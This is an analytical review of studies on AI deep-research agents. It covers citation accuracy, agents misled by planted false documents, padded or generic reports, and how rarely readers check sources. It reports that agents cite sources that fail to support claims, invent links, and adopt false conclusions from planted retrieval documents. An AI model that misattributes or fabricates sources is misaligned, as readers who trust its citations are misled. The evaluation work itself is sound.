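Venkit and colleagues asked each system 303 questions through its public website. The 168 debate questions came from ProCon, a site that presents both sides of public controversies. Experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine supplied the other 135. The results describe the products as of 27 August 2025. The table shows the research agents, and You.com's YouChat appears twice because the team tested two of its research modes.

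| Research agent | Statements per report | Sources listed | Citations per statement | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 142 | 18 | 1.4 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 53 | 57 | 0.8 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 37 | 4 | 0.3 | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 30 | 8 | 0.2 | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 24 | 33 | 0.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% |
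| YouChat ARI | 39 | 199 | 1.7 | 62.9% | 39.3% |

GPT-5 did best of the six, but about one in five of its citations led to a source that did not support the statement. For the other five, the share ranged from more than a quarter to three fifths.

Some of these figures deserve little weight. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3 per cent in its results table but 40.3 per cent in its text. Perplexity's 97.5 per cent does not fit the paper's other averages. The researchers counted 30 statements in a typical Perplexity report and classed 22.5 per cent of them, or about 7, as relevant. If 97.5 per cent of those had no support, six reports would contain only one supported relevant statement between them. But a typical report had about 6 citations, and 58 per cent of them were accurate, so it should have contained three or four supported statements. Both results can hold only if nearly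 all the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge had classed as irrelevant. That is unlikely, because the researchers told the judge that sentences with a citation are almost always relevant. Copilot's figures have the same problem.

GPT-5's result is odd in a different way, because its relevant statements (87.5 per cent) and unsupported statements (12.5 per cent) add up to exactly 100, as do ARI's. The definitions don't require this, since the unsupported share is a fraction of the relevant statements only. The team may not have followed its own formula for one of the two measures. GPT-5 also had the highest citation accuracy, which doesn't depend on relevance, so its lead is more certain than the 12.5 per cent figure.

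The Gemini reports that Venkit and colleagues studied look suspiciously short. They averaged 24 statements and about 5 citations, while Rao and colleagues found an average of 113 links in reports from Google's agent. The two teams asked different questions, but the gap is so large that the software that copied the shorter reports from Google's website may have missed most of the text.

All the support figures also depend on the judge, which made about 80,000 comparisons. On a sample of 100, its labels correlated with those of human annotators at 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. If both had found support in half of the cases, they would have agreed on about 81 of the 100. Errors at that rate could reverse the order of two systems a few points apart, but they can hardly explain the 40-point gap between GPT-5 and ARI. The judge could also label support as partial, while the matrix allows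 only yes or no, so the results depend on how the researchers counted the partial labels.

### A stricter test of newer models

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the accounting and consulting firm PwC in the United States, audited newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers gave 14 models web search and instructions to write a cited report. They did not test commercial products such as ChatGPT's Deep Research. For each citation, software tested whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it contained the facts in the sentence that cited it.

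For the eleven models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, between 94 and 100 per cent of links worked, which suggests that dead links are less of a problem than they were in the systems that Rao and colleagues tested. Between 81 and 96 per cent of pages were on topic. Claims passed the fact check much less often, from 39 per cent of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models did not always do better. Claims from Claude Opus 4.6 passed 54 per cent of the time, well below the rate for Opus 4.5, and those from GPT-5.4 passed 48 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2.

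A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will therefore nearly always find a working page about the right subject. She has to read it to find out whether it contains the claim. Voters in Search Arena rewarded citations to pages that were on the right subject but didn't support the claim almost as much as citations to pages that supported it.

The term "fact check" is misleading, because the judge compared each sentence only with the page it cited. A true claim fails if the page does not contain it or if the judge is uncertain. Uncertainty may be the right answer when the page is vague or the claim is loosely worded, and it isn't evidence that the citation is wrong.

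The software that matched citations to sentences may have lowered the scores further. When a passage has a citation only at the end, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose an agent writes three sentences of its own reasoning and then a fourth with a figure and a link. If the figure is on the linked page, a reader would call the citation good, but the audit could count one pass and three failures. Onweller and colleagues defend the rule by saying that language models often use one reference for several related claims. The rule is fair for those passages, since a reader would also expect the page to support all the claims.

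The judge also compared a sentence with each of its sources separately. A sentence that combines a number from one page with a number from another, and cites both pages, can therefore fail twice even though the two pages together fully support it.

The judge may also have checked facts against only the start of long pages. When checking whether pages were on topic, the researchers cut each one to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They do not mention doing this for the fact check, but if they cut pages there too, any fact further down would count as missing.

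So the audit probably overstates how often citations fail, but it is hard to estimate by how much. The researchers reviewed between 50 and 100 of the judge's decisions by hand but didn't report a rate of agreement. A high score is possible under the audit's rules, since Claude Opus 4.5 reached 77 per cent. DeepTRACE, which matches citations to statements differently, produced a similar range for its research agents, from 39 to 79 per cent.

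In one test, the researchers varied how many tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make. The table shows the share of claims that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every setting, at least 92 per cent of links worked and at least 92 per cent of pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. They think an agent that has collected many pages can still find one on the right subject, but increasingly attributes facts to the wrong pages.

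That explanation is plausible, but the scoring could also account for part of the fall. An agent with two tool calls probably writes a few simple statements, each drawn from one page. With 150 calls, it can combine facts from several pages in one sentence, but the judge compares that sentence with only one page at a time.

The samples may also have been small. The paper gives no sample size for this test, but the results for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50 tool calls would fit 30 passes among only 49 citations. GPT-5.4's score fell by 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, by only 9 between 10 and 100, and by 20 between 100 and 150, and small samples often produce jumps like these. The main comparison of the 14 models may also have been smaller than planned. The researchers describe a set of 130 questions, but the published success rates, such as 83.3 and 96.7 per cent, fit 30 questions per model and can't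 come from 130. Both models' scores fell over most of the range of tool calls, so the downward trend is fairly convincing, but the exact size of the fall is not.

### When the source itself is wrong

A citation can pass all of these tests and still mislead, because the cited page may be wrong. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what research agents do with such pages. For each of 100 research questions, the team chose a conclusion and confirmed from authoritative sources that it was false. A language model then wrote documents arguing for it. These resembled scientific papers, news articles, blogs or social media posts, and named institutions of high, medium or low standing as their source. The team kept only the 5,933 documents that five language models with web search all classed as misleading.

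They inserted these documents into the material that two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, could retrieve, rather than publishing them on the web. They ran each agent on three language models in turn. A report counted as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it.

None of the reports endorsed the false conclusion when there was no planted document, but 54.7 per cent did on average when there was one. Planting more documents made little difference, with rates of 61.0 per cent for three and 58.3 per cent for five.

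Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5 per cent of reports when the misleading material arrived before the research began, and in 85.5 per cent when it arrived just before they wrote the report. An agent that sees a false claim early may still find better evidence to replace it.

Surface cues affected the agents as well as human readers. Documents in the style of a scientific paper led to failure in 61.0 per cent of reports, and social media posts in 37.5 per cent, although both argued for the same conclusions. Replacing a prestigious institution with an obscure one lowered the rate from 61.0 to 46.2 per cent. A document's style can therefore affect someone who reads only a report by an agent that accepted it.

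Zhu and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research. They could not change its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files and left web search on. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 27 per cent of reports with one document and 54 per cent with three. When the documents came from institutions of low standing, the rate was 8 per cent. This test resembles ordinary web research less closely, because an agent has some reason to rely on files its user provides.

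The 54.7 per cent failure rate applies when the material already contains a document written for that very question. The share of ordinary reports that reach false conclusions depends on how often agents come across such pages, which the experiment did not measure. Some of the planted conclusions concerned things that do not exist, and an agent is unlikely to find a page refuting the existence of an imaginary study.

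The three language models that ran the open-source agents could recognise the falsehoods in the documents when checking was their only task, but often did not do so during a research task. All three were among the five models that had classed every document as misleading. Asking for more checking helped only partly. The researchers told DeerFlow to treat whatever it found as unverified, and had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Even with both measures, between 15 and 62 per cent of reports endorsed the false conclusion, depending on the language model.

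DeepTRACE would count a statement from one of these documents as supported, and the checks in *Cited but Not Verified* would pass it too, because neither audit tested whether the sources were right.

### Whether the selection is fair

DeepTRACE's closest measure of fair selection is one-sidedness. Each of its debate questions leaned to one side, for example by asking why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. DeepTRACE counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement on each side.

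A report with 142 statements should easily have room for both sides of a question, but 54.7 per cent of GPT-5 Deep Research's answers gave only one. The rate was between 63 and 95 per cent for the other agents except ARI, whose answers always included both sides. In one pair of examples, GPT-5 was asked why we should ban bottled water and, separately, why we should not. Each report argued mostly for the side that the question favoured.

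Someone who asks for reasons to ban bottled water has asked for a one-sided answer. That answer becomes a problem if she mistakes it for an overview of the debate, or passes it to a colleague who never saw the question. Checking the citations would not reveal the problem to either of them, since every one could be accurate. But the research agents' answers were more cautiously worded than those of AI search engines. Venkit and colleagues classed fewer than 20 per cent of the agents' debate answers as both one-sided and strongly confident, compared with 82 per cent for Perplexity's ordinary search.

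### How often people misquote their sources

People get citations wrong too. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations, most of them in journal articles. A quotation here is any claim attributed to a source, and it is wrong if the source does not fully support it. They estimate that 16.9 per cent of quotations are wrong, and that about half of these are serious errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all. In a typical minor error, a writer referred to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

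Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, had put the total error rate at 25.4 per cent. Many of the underlying studies reported how many references they checked but not how many quotations, and writers often cite the same reference more than once. In the new analysis, the two researchers estimated the missing quotation counts. When they applied the same method to the studies in their earlier review, the rate fell to 17.0 per cent. They found no improvement in accuracy from 1984 to 2022.

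About 83 per cent of the human quotations were therefore accurate, compared with 39 to 79 per cent of citations from the research agents in DeepTRACE and 39 to 77 per cent from the large developers' models in *Cited but Not Verified*. The best AI results come close to the human average, but most are well below it. The human studies vary widely, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new one could find anything from 5 to 46 per cent of quotations wrong.

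The comparison is rough, because people judged the human quotations and language models judged the AI ones, partly under rules that count doubtful cases as failures. Medical journal articles also go through peer review. A manager who orders an AI report instead of asking a junior analyst would want to know how often junior analysts misquote their sources, which the medical journal figures don't measure.

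The human rate matters for overreliance because readers learned how much to trust citations by reading text that people wrote. Suppose a reader expects five in six citations to support the claims they are attached to, roughly the rate in medical journals. If only half of the citations in an AI report do so, her confidence in them is 33 percentage points too high, though it would be reasonable for a journal article.

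### Whether longer reports have worse citations

Some of these researchers conclude that systems that give more citations give worse ones. Onweller and colleagues found that OpenAI's models cited the most and passed the fact check 39 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 to 77 per cent for Anthropic's. Rao and colleagues tested chatbot answers and found that GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question, with 8.5 per cent of them dead, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11, with 4.2 per cent dead. LegalCiteTrust, a project on legal citations, also found that reliability tended to fall as the number of references rose.

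But the same studies include exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 28 links per question, fewer than GPT-5.1, and slightly more of them were dead. OpenAI's research agent averaged 41 links per report and invented 3.5 per cent of them. Four of the company's chatbots gave only three or four links per answer but invented 5 to 9 per cent of them.

The clearest exception is in DeepTRACE, where GPT-5's reports were by far the longest of any agent's but had the smallest share of unsupported statements and the most accurate citations. The pattern for citation density depends on one agent, ARI, which had the most citations per statement and the lowest accuracy. Among the other five agents, accuracy rises with density, from between 50 and 58 per cent at 0.2 citations per statement to 79 per cent at 1.4. Human writing shows little sign of a link between the number of references and the rate of errors.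 Of the studies in Baethge and Jergas's review that looked for one, two found a link and 14 did not.

Comparing different tools cannot show how length affects accuracy, because a better search engine and a better model might make reports both longer and more accurate. Someone who always uses the same tool needs to know whether its longer reports deserve less confidence than its shorter ones. Only the test with different numbers of tool calls comes close to measuring this. It suggests that longer reports do deserve less confidence, but it varied how much the agent searched rather than how much it wrote.

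The evidence supports a modest form of the critics' claim. Across tools, neither length nor the number of citations reliably indicates how well a report's sources support it. A reader who trusts heavily cited reports more would have been right about GPT-5's reports in August 2025 and badly wrong about ARI's, and she could not have told the two cases apart by the number of citations. The claim about accuracy has had less testing, since none of these audits counted how many statements in ordinary reports were true.

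A low failure rate can also leave many failures in a long report. GPT-5's reports contained about 124 relevant statements on average. If the listed sources did not support 12.5 per cent of them, each report had about 15 unsupported statements. Any one claim taken from such a report is probably supported, but a reader who accepts the whole report also accepts the unsupported statements.

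## When a report is complete, padded or generic

A report can cite its sources accurately and still be a poor answer. Users complain that reports leave things out, run too long or tell them only what everyone knows, often all at once, but these are different faults. A report is complete if it covers what the question needs, padded if someone could cut text without making the answer worse for the reader, and generic if it would serve equally well for a different asker or a different question.

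You can't tell from a report's length whether it is complete, padded or generic. A 15,000-word report may have nothing to cut, while a ten-page report on heat pumps that covers their history but not their price is both padded and incomplete.

Whether a passage is padding depends on who reads it. If the heat pump report opens by explaining how the machine works, a homeowner may need the explanation, while a heating engineer can skip it. Venkit and colleagues counted relevant statements without a particular reader in mind, so they could identify only the most obvious filler. An agent that doesn't know its reader has a reason to keep the explanation, because it takes up half a minute of the engineer's time, and without it the homeowner might misunderstand the rest of the report.

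It is harder to judge whether a repeated caveat is padding. If all eight sections warn that savings depend on insulation, seven of the warnings are redundant for someone who reads from start to finish. But people also open a long report at the section they want, or paste one section into an email, and then that section needs the warning. Attaching it to the figure ("30 per cent in a well-insulated house") serves both kinds of reader and adds four words.

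A correct survey can also fail to answer the question. Econlib's *the limits of deep research* quotes a prompt that the economist Tyler Cowen gave OpenAI's tool about USAID, the American foreign aid agency. Cowen asked for the best sources on the agency's costs and benefits, and for "an actual assessment". An accurate summary of twenty studies would meet only the first request. Shortening the summary would not help, because it lacks a conclusion, which might take only one sentence to add.

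Being generic is not always a fault, since a textbook explanation is supposed to serve every student. Cowen also asked for a ten-page paper on David Ricardo's theory of rent, and The Economist's *The danger of relying on OpenAI’s Deep Research* (2025) judged the result a respectable addition to any textbook.

### What the reports left out

FutureSearch, a company that tested OpenAI's tool in early 2025, asked it for a table of every software product made by the security firm Check Point and how each relates to types of cyber attack. The table listed 34 of the 45 products, with no obvious sign that any were missing. Of its 170 cells, 118 were correct, so someone who checked every cell would have called it 69 per cent accurate. But a full table would have had 225 cells, and the tool had correctly filled in just over half of them.

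The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski described a similar disappointment around the same time in *The shallowness of Deep Research*. He requested antibody measurements after vaccination from every available study of one coronavirus variant, as data files with named columns. The tool returned a long written summary he had not wanted and a sparse table, although his own group had published hundreds of such measurements the year before. He thought the summary was passable as an overview of a few papers, but "not the correct response to the original problem". When prompted to specify which measure to extract, he had told the tool to use its scientific judgement. A fuller reply might have helped, but he argues that a good PhD student would know not to ignore half a table without being told.

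In *The Deep Research problem*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans checked a sample report from OpenAI's product page on smartphones, a market he knows well. The report listed Japan as 69 per cent iPhone and 31 per cent Android. Evans traced one of its two sources to a research firm whose figures were nearly the reverse, 63 per cent Android and 36 per cent iPhone. A Japanese regulator's survey found 53 per cent Android and 47 per cent iPhone.

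Most of that is plain inaccuracy, but Evans also found the question ambiguous, because "adoption" could mean phones sold, phones in use, share of use or money spent on apps. The report's other source measures web traffic, which over-represents iPhones because their owners browse more. Even a correctly copied traffic figure would have been incomplete without a note that it isn't a count of phones.

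Revising a report can also make it less complete. In *Adventures with Deep Research*, John Quiggin (2025) describes using an AI research tool to find out what had happened to housework in single-person households. The work began well. The tool pointed him to a recent book he had not known and to the subject of "life administration", such as paying bills online, though it missed Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother*, which he considers a classic. When he noticed that the references were incomplete and asked for new drafts, each one lost more material and read worse than the last. He recovered the good version only because his word processor had kept backups.

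Readers noticed all these gaps because they already knew what belonged there or had seen an earlier draft. A colleague who received only Quiggin's last version would have had no reason to suspect that an earlier one contained more.

### Reports that could have been for anyone

*The Economist*'s columnist tried the tool within two weeks of its launch and called its prose leaden. The more serious complaint was that it favoured ideas people discuss often over the best ones. It assumed that American income inequality had risen steeply since the 1960s unless the user prompted it otherwise, although many experts think inequality has stayed flat or risen only a little. It also repeated the popular belief that Adam Smith used the phrase "invisible hand" to mean the benefits of free markets, even though it had information about a 1994 paper by the historian Emma Rothschild that rejects this reading.

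It is reasonable for a beginner to learn the conventional view first. The columnist was worried about people who make their living from original thinking, such as investors and public intellectuals, for whom the common view is of little use. But a beginner also needs to know that experts disagree, so the generic report on inequality is also incomplete.

In 2025, a blogger at Educators Technology tested how similar AI research reports are by running one prompt about visual communication in research twice, a day apart. The two reports had 27 and 32 sources, much the same structure and nearly the same opening claim, that charts help readers understand and remember findings. The blogger feared that two researchers on one topic would end up with almost the same literature review. That may be so, but the same question should get much the same answer. To show that the tool is generic, someone would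 have to change the asker or the question and still get much the same report.

The two reports cited different papers for the same opening claim. Both papers were relevant, and no doubt many others make the same point. Still, we would expect this difference if the tool added its citations after writing, as Anthropic's does.

Generic text is a bigger problem when one person generates it and another has to read it. "Workslop" is a recent term for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the real thinking to the recipient. In academia, Kucharski had seen a growing number of PhD applications with project proposals evidently copied from ChatGPT. These scored among the weakest, and were too generic and unoriginal, with poorly chosen references. He expected proposals from Deep Research to do somewhat better, but not well enough to be shortlisted.

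These applicants didn't fool their reader, which counts against the idea that polish reliably persuades. But Kucharski is an expert whose job was to find fault, and he could only count the proposals he recognised as written with ChatGPT. If some applicants used it more carefully, he may have thought they wrote their proposals themselves.

By 2026, professionals were making related complaints about newer tools. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), a team at the bank JPMorganChase, tested research agents on professional investment research and found that the agents fell short. The team recommends agents built specially for finance.

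### Satisfied users

The most systematic early praise comes from *These experts were stunned by OpenAI Deep Research*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI in February 2025. Nineteen readers each sent in a difficult question from their own field and received two reports, one from OpenAI's tool and one from Google's, without being told which was which.

Rick Wolnitzek, a retired architect, asked for a building code checklist for a 100,000-square-foot educational building. OpenAI's tool consulted 21 sources and produced 15,000 words in 28 minutes. He rated the result at the level of an experienced professional's work and thought it would save six to eight hours or more. An antitrust lawyer compared her 8,000-word report favourably with the work of an entry-level attorney. A mechanical engineer who asked how to build a hydrogen plant got a 4,000-word report in four minutes and estimated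 that a professional would need a week to match it. Seven of the 19 rated OpenAI's report at or near the level of an experienced professional.

These people could judge the content, so their praise is worth more than a novice's. Some noticed omissions, such as Donald Trump's election. But one of the measures was how long a person would need to write something comparable, which favors long reports because padding also takes time to write. Most participants said at least ten hours.

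Wolnitzek's checklist shows that a generic report can be useful. The tool gathered rules from Arkansas, a county in Nevada, California and a city in Washington state to get around a paywall. Architects designing a real school would still have to look up the local code, but Wolnitzek thought the whole design team could use the checklist as a reference.

Quiggin, by contrast, values the tool for finding literature he can cite. In the earlier post, which he signed John Q, he describes asking it a question for his book: whether theorists of the demographic transition, the shift from high to low birth and death rates, expected population to settle at a stable level. The long answer amounted to a qualified "yes". Nearly all of it would be padding for someone who wanted only the "yes", but Quiggin wanted the references, and the prose around them didn't bother him much. He is also content to cite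 a paper from its abstract unless he means to criticise it or use its methods, so he has less to check.

In the comments, a reader said another research tool had produced a less useful result. Five of its nine references covered a minuscule part of the topic, as if a student writing an overview of Chinese history had spent half the time on one battle. Checking each reference, as Quiggin does, would not reveal that the set was poorly chosen.

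Several critics still see uses for the tool. Evans thinks an expert could use it to write 20 pages in a couple of hours instead of a couple of days, fixing the mistakes along the way. *The Economist* advised readers to use it even at $200 a month. Kucharski would use it to check whether he had missed anything. The analyst Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Deep Research and Knowledge Value* that he had gained a new employee for the same monthly price. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* acknowledged the mistakes but called the speed and average quality of analysis "a remarkable step forward".

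So the praise and the complaints are largely compatible. An expert who wants a draft, a list of leads or a second look can tolerate padding and fill gaps. Kucharski's complaint was about a request for finished data, and the response gave him nothing he could repair.

### Scoring coverage and readability separately

Most of these accounts concern the first versions of the tools. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated much newer ones on 40 tasks in Chinese and English, collecting 360 reports from nine systems. A language model, GPT-5.5, graded the reports. It scored coverage with a checklist, one report at a time, and compared reports in pairs for reasoning and readability. The definition of readability includes how efficiently someone can read the report.

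| System | Coverage | Reasoning | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 93.6 | 82.6 | 66.6 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 93.1 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| Kimi Researcher | 90.9 | 70.2 | 74.5 |
| Claude Research | 86.7 | 52.0 | 45.3 |
| MiniMax Agent | 84.4 | 47.3 | 57.6 |
| DuMate Deep Research | 82.9 | 35.1 | 44.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.3 | 35.5 | 33.4 |
| GPT Researcher | 78.9 | 36.4 | 46.3 |
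| Qwen Deep Research | 70.2 | 16.1 | 12.4 |

The coverage score measures how far a report met fixed requirements, so every system could score 90. The other two columns compare each system with its rivals, so they average about 50 however good or bad the reports are. These scores are therefore not evidence that the reports cover their questions well but reason and read badly.

The systems' ranking is more informative. The same three lead in every column, so good coverage does not have to make a report hard to read, though it can. In a different set of reports, used for some of the team's experiments, LongCat scored 90 for coverage and had the best insight score of seven systems, but came sixth for readability. The table's favourable figures for LongCat also warrant some caution, because several of the researchers who ran the comparison work for its developer, Meituan.

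Whether a report is complete also depends on who asked for it. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two reports on Japan's elderly consumer market up to 2050. One estimates total demand, which could stay stable if higher spending per person offsets a smaller elderly population. The other divides the market into groups, such as people living alone who need deliveries and active retirees who travel. Both address the task, but a finance ministry would probably want the first and a travel company the second, and the task doesn't identify who is asking.

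To check whether the grades matched human preferences, one team member compared 80 pairs of reports without seeing the automated grades. The combined method agreed with this reviewer on 69 pairs. Asking GPT-5.5 which of two reports was better did about as well, with 67. The scoring methods of the three benchmarks that supplied the tasks agreed on only 51. One person's preferences are a narrow standard. The paper also gives no report lengths, so it is unclear whether the reviewer preferred shorter reports.

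### Where padding and sameness come from

One proposed cause is that graders reward coverage. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a widely used test for research agents, measures both the number of effective citations in a report and their accuracy. An agent can raise the number by adding citations the reader doesn't need. In CompareDR, 669 of the 1,099 grading criteria concern coverage, although fixed weights limit coverage to 30 per cent of the total score.

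Wu and colleagues also had an AI system make three edited versions of each of 40 reports, one better, one worse and one of equal quality, keeping the facts and topics the same. People confirmed that the edits had worked as planned. A grader that scored each report separately detected only 6 of the 40 improvements, while a method that also compared reports in pairs detected 32. On the 25 judgements about readability, separate scoring was right 6 times and the pairwise method 21 times. Both methods' scores are probably inflated because the team tuned them on these same reports, but the gap is large.

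A developer who tunes an agent to score well with a grader of the first kind would gain little from making reports easier to read. The experiment does not show that such graders give padded reports higher scores, or that any company used one to train its product.

There is more direct evidence that language models favour length when they act as judges, as three of the four did in Hou and colleagues' analysis. But those judges were comparing single answers to scientific questions, and it is a guess that companies train their agents in a way that carries this preference into commercial reports. The guess is reasonable, since customers also seem to favour length when they value a report by the hours it would take to write.

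Users may be partly to blame, because many prompts don't say who is asking or why. If a prompt doesn't say that the reader is an expert, the agent has no basis for leaving out what an expert already knows. *The Economist* found that a prompt could steer the tool away from the conventional view of inequality. Yet Kucharski specified the variant, the dates and the columns, and still got an essay. None of these users sent the same question with and without a description of themselves, which would be a simple test of how much the description matters.

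*The Economist* attributes generic content to the tool's reliance on plentiful, easily accessible sources, such as newspapers, when better data may be behind a paywall. The Educators Technology blogger also blamed paywalls, after finding almost the same favourite sources in both reports. But access can't be the whole explanation. When FutureSearch asked for the size of the global alternative meat market in 2023, the tool answered $7.2 billion, from a weaker source, even though it reported reading the authoritative study, which put the figure at $6.4 billion.

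### What padding costs the reader

Wolnitzek's checklist takes an hour to read at 250 words a minute. That is worthwhile for someone who would otherwise spend a day writing it, but not for someone who only wanted to know how many toilets a school needs. Length can also make an answer hard to find or separate it from its conditions. A reader who finds a "yes" on page two may stop before reaching the qualification on page six.

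Padding also makes a report harder to check. Evans points out that a table saves him no time if he has to verify every number in it. Readers of a long report can save time by checking only the claims they need, if they can tell which those are.

Suppose a report makes 100 claims, of which 20 bear on the reader's decision and 80 are background. Background is often common knowledge and easy to get right, so suppose 76 of the 80 background claims are correct, but only 15 of the other 20. The whole report is then 91 per cent accurate, but the part she will act on is only 75 per cent accurate. If she checks 10 claims at random, only 2 on average will matter to her decision, and she will probably find one error or none. She may conclude that the report is about 90 per cent right and put too much trust in the claims she needs. If she first marks those 20 claims and checks 10 of them, she can expect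 to find two or three errors.

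## Whether readers check the sources

Citations protect readers from errors only if readers check them, and critics of AI research reports say few do. A reader can check a citation by hovering over it to see the address, or go further by opening the source, looking for the relevant passage, and judging whether it supports the claim.

Each step in checking a source takes longer than the one before and catches errors that the earlier steps miss. Most studies of readers' behaviour measure only whether readers hover over a citation or open the source, because a website can log those actions. A click shows that someone opened a page, but they may have closed it five seconds later. Click counts can also miss checking by readers who find the paper through a search engine or already know it.

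### Clicks on short answers

For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 undergraduates questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, to put to nine AI systems. They told the students to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, but didn't mention the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of students hovering over references and clicking on them, at about 22 and 12 per cent respectively. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 on a five-point scale, even for some systems whose references the researchers had rated poorly.

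The paper doesn't make clear whether these rates are shares of references or shares of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so if the students clicked on 12 per cent of its references, they opened about one source per answer, which is a respectable check on a short text. If they clicked on something in 12 per cent of its answers, they checked very little, because they opened no sources for the other 88 per cent.

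Ouyang and Narechania suggest that the students' high satisfaction despite little checking may be a sign of a "trust gap." But students may be right to be satisfied with a correct answer to an easy question, and the study doesn't compare satisfaction with the accuracy of the answers. The researchers acknowledge that the study is small and preliminary. The students were also told to evaluate accuracy, which probably made them check more than they would at home.

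*Google users are less likely to click on links*, by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, analysed the ordinary browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary, a short text above the search results. People clicked on a link in the summary in 1 per cent of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when there was a summary and 15 per cent when there wasn't.

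That gap doesn't prove that summaries stop people from clicking. Google shows summaries more often for long searches and for questions, and a short answer may be all that those searches need. The 1 per cent figure could also be slightly low, because Pew reran the searches in April to see which links Google offered, and counted only the first three links in each summary. The median summary was 67 words long and users hadn't asked for one, so they had less reason to check it than someone who commissions a report.

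Readers of text written by people rarely click on references either. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi et al., 2020) logged every click on a reference in the English Wikipedia for a month. Readers clicked on one in 0.29 per cent of page views (0.56 per cent on desktop computers and 0.13 per cent on phones). Clicks were more common on short and low-quality articles, which suggests that many of these readers were looking for information the article lacked rather than checking what it said.

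### Clicks on real reports

The best public record of how people use AI research reports comes from Asta, a research tool made by the Allen Institute for AI. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) released anonymous logs of more than 250,000 queries made from February to August 2025 by users who had agreed to share them. One part of Asta finds papers, and the other, ScholarQA, takes about two minutes to write a multi-section report with inline citations. Clicking a citation opens a card with excerpts from the paper and a link to its page on Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine.

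A language model graded about 10,000 of these reports as good or bad. Users followed at least one link to a paper in only 5.5 per cent of the good reports and 3.9 per cent of the bad ones.

Readers may still have checked claims in those 19, because the excerpts on the cards let them compare a claim with its source without leaving the report, which a count of link clicks doesn't capture. Clicks on the cards rose by 27 per cent between a user's first query and their fourth, which Haddad and colleagues interpret as users discovering that they can verify claims. But people who find a tool useful are also more likely to reach a fourth query, so some of the rise may be due to differences between the users who stayed and those who left.

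The median ScholarQA session lasted 8 minutes, or about 6 without the wait for the report. That is enough time to read a few sections or check a couple of sources, but hardly both. About half of users returned to an earlier report, often hours later, so they may have spent longer on it in total.

Clicking through to a paper can also mean that the reader found something worth reading. Haddad and colleagues treat link clicks as a sign of success, because people who click are more likely to return. This may explain why users clicked more often in reports that the language model graded as good. But those grades are a weak guide to quality. They matched users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings 74 per cent of the time, and grading every report as good would have matched them 72 per cent of the time. It is therefore hard to tell from the logs whether readers check more when a report is bad.

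Asta's users may open papers more often than the general public does, since they chose a tool for scientific research. No comparable public log seems to exist for the research agents of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Haddad and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of how people use their chatbots, but not the interaction data behind them.

The table compares these rates with the hovering that Ding and colleagues recorded in their experiment on trust. The units differ, so only large gaps are informative.

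| Study | Text | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi | Wikipedia articles | Page views with a click on a reference | 0.29% |
| Pew Research Center | Google's AI summaries | Visits with a click on a link in the summary | 1% |
| Haddad and colleagues | Asta's research reports | Reports with a click through to a paper | 3.9–5.5% |
| Ding and colleagues | Answers of up to three sentences | Cited answers with a hover over a citation | 9.8% |
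| Ouyang and Narechania | ChatGPT's answers | Clicks on references | about 12% |

Readers of AI text click on sources at least as often as Wikipedia's readers do, so AI did not create the habit of ignoring references. But an AI research report may have only one reader, and if that person doesn't check it, nobody does. Thousands of people may read a Wikipedia article. On Piccardi's figures, an article with 10,000 views would get about 29 views in which someone clicks on a reference, and any of those readers could correct an error for everyone else. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on Wikipedia's readers, puts Wikipedia's total at more than 14 million reference clicks in a month.

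Checking by many readers also has limits. A commenter on John Q's post about Deep Research complained that Wikipedia's pages on chip manufacturing were full of statements that Intel would put something into production in 2023. The references were accurate, but nobody had gone back to check whether Intel had done so.

### What researchers say about their own checking

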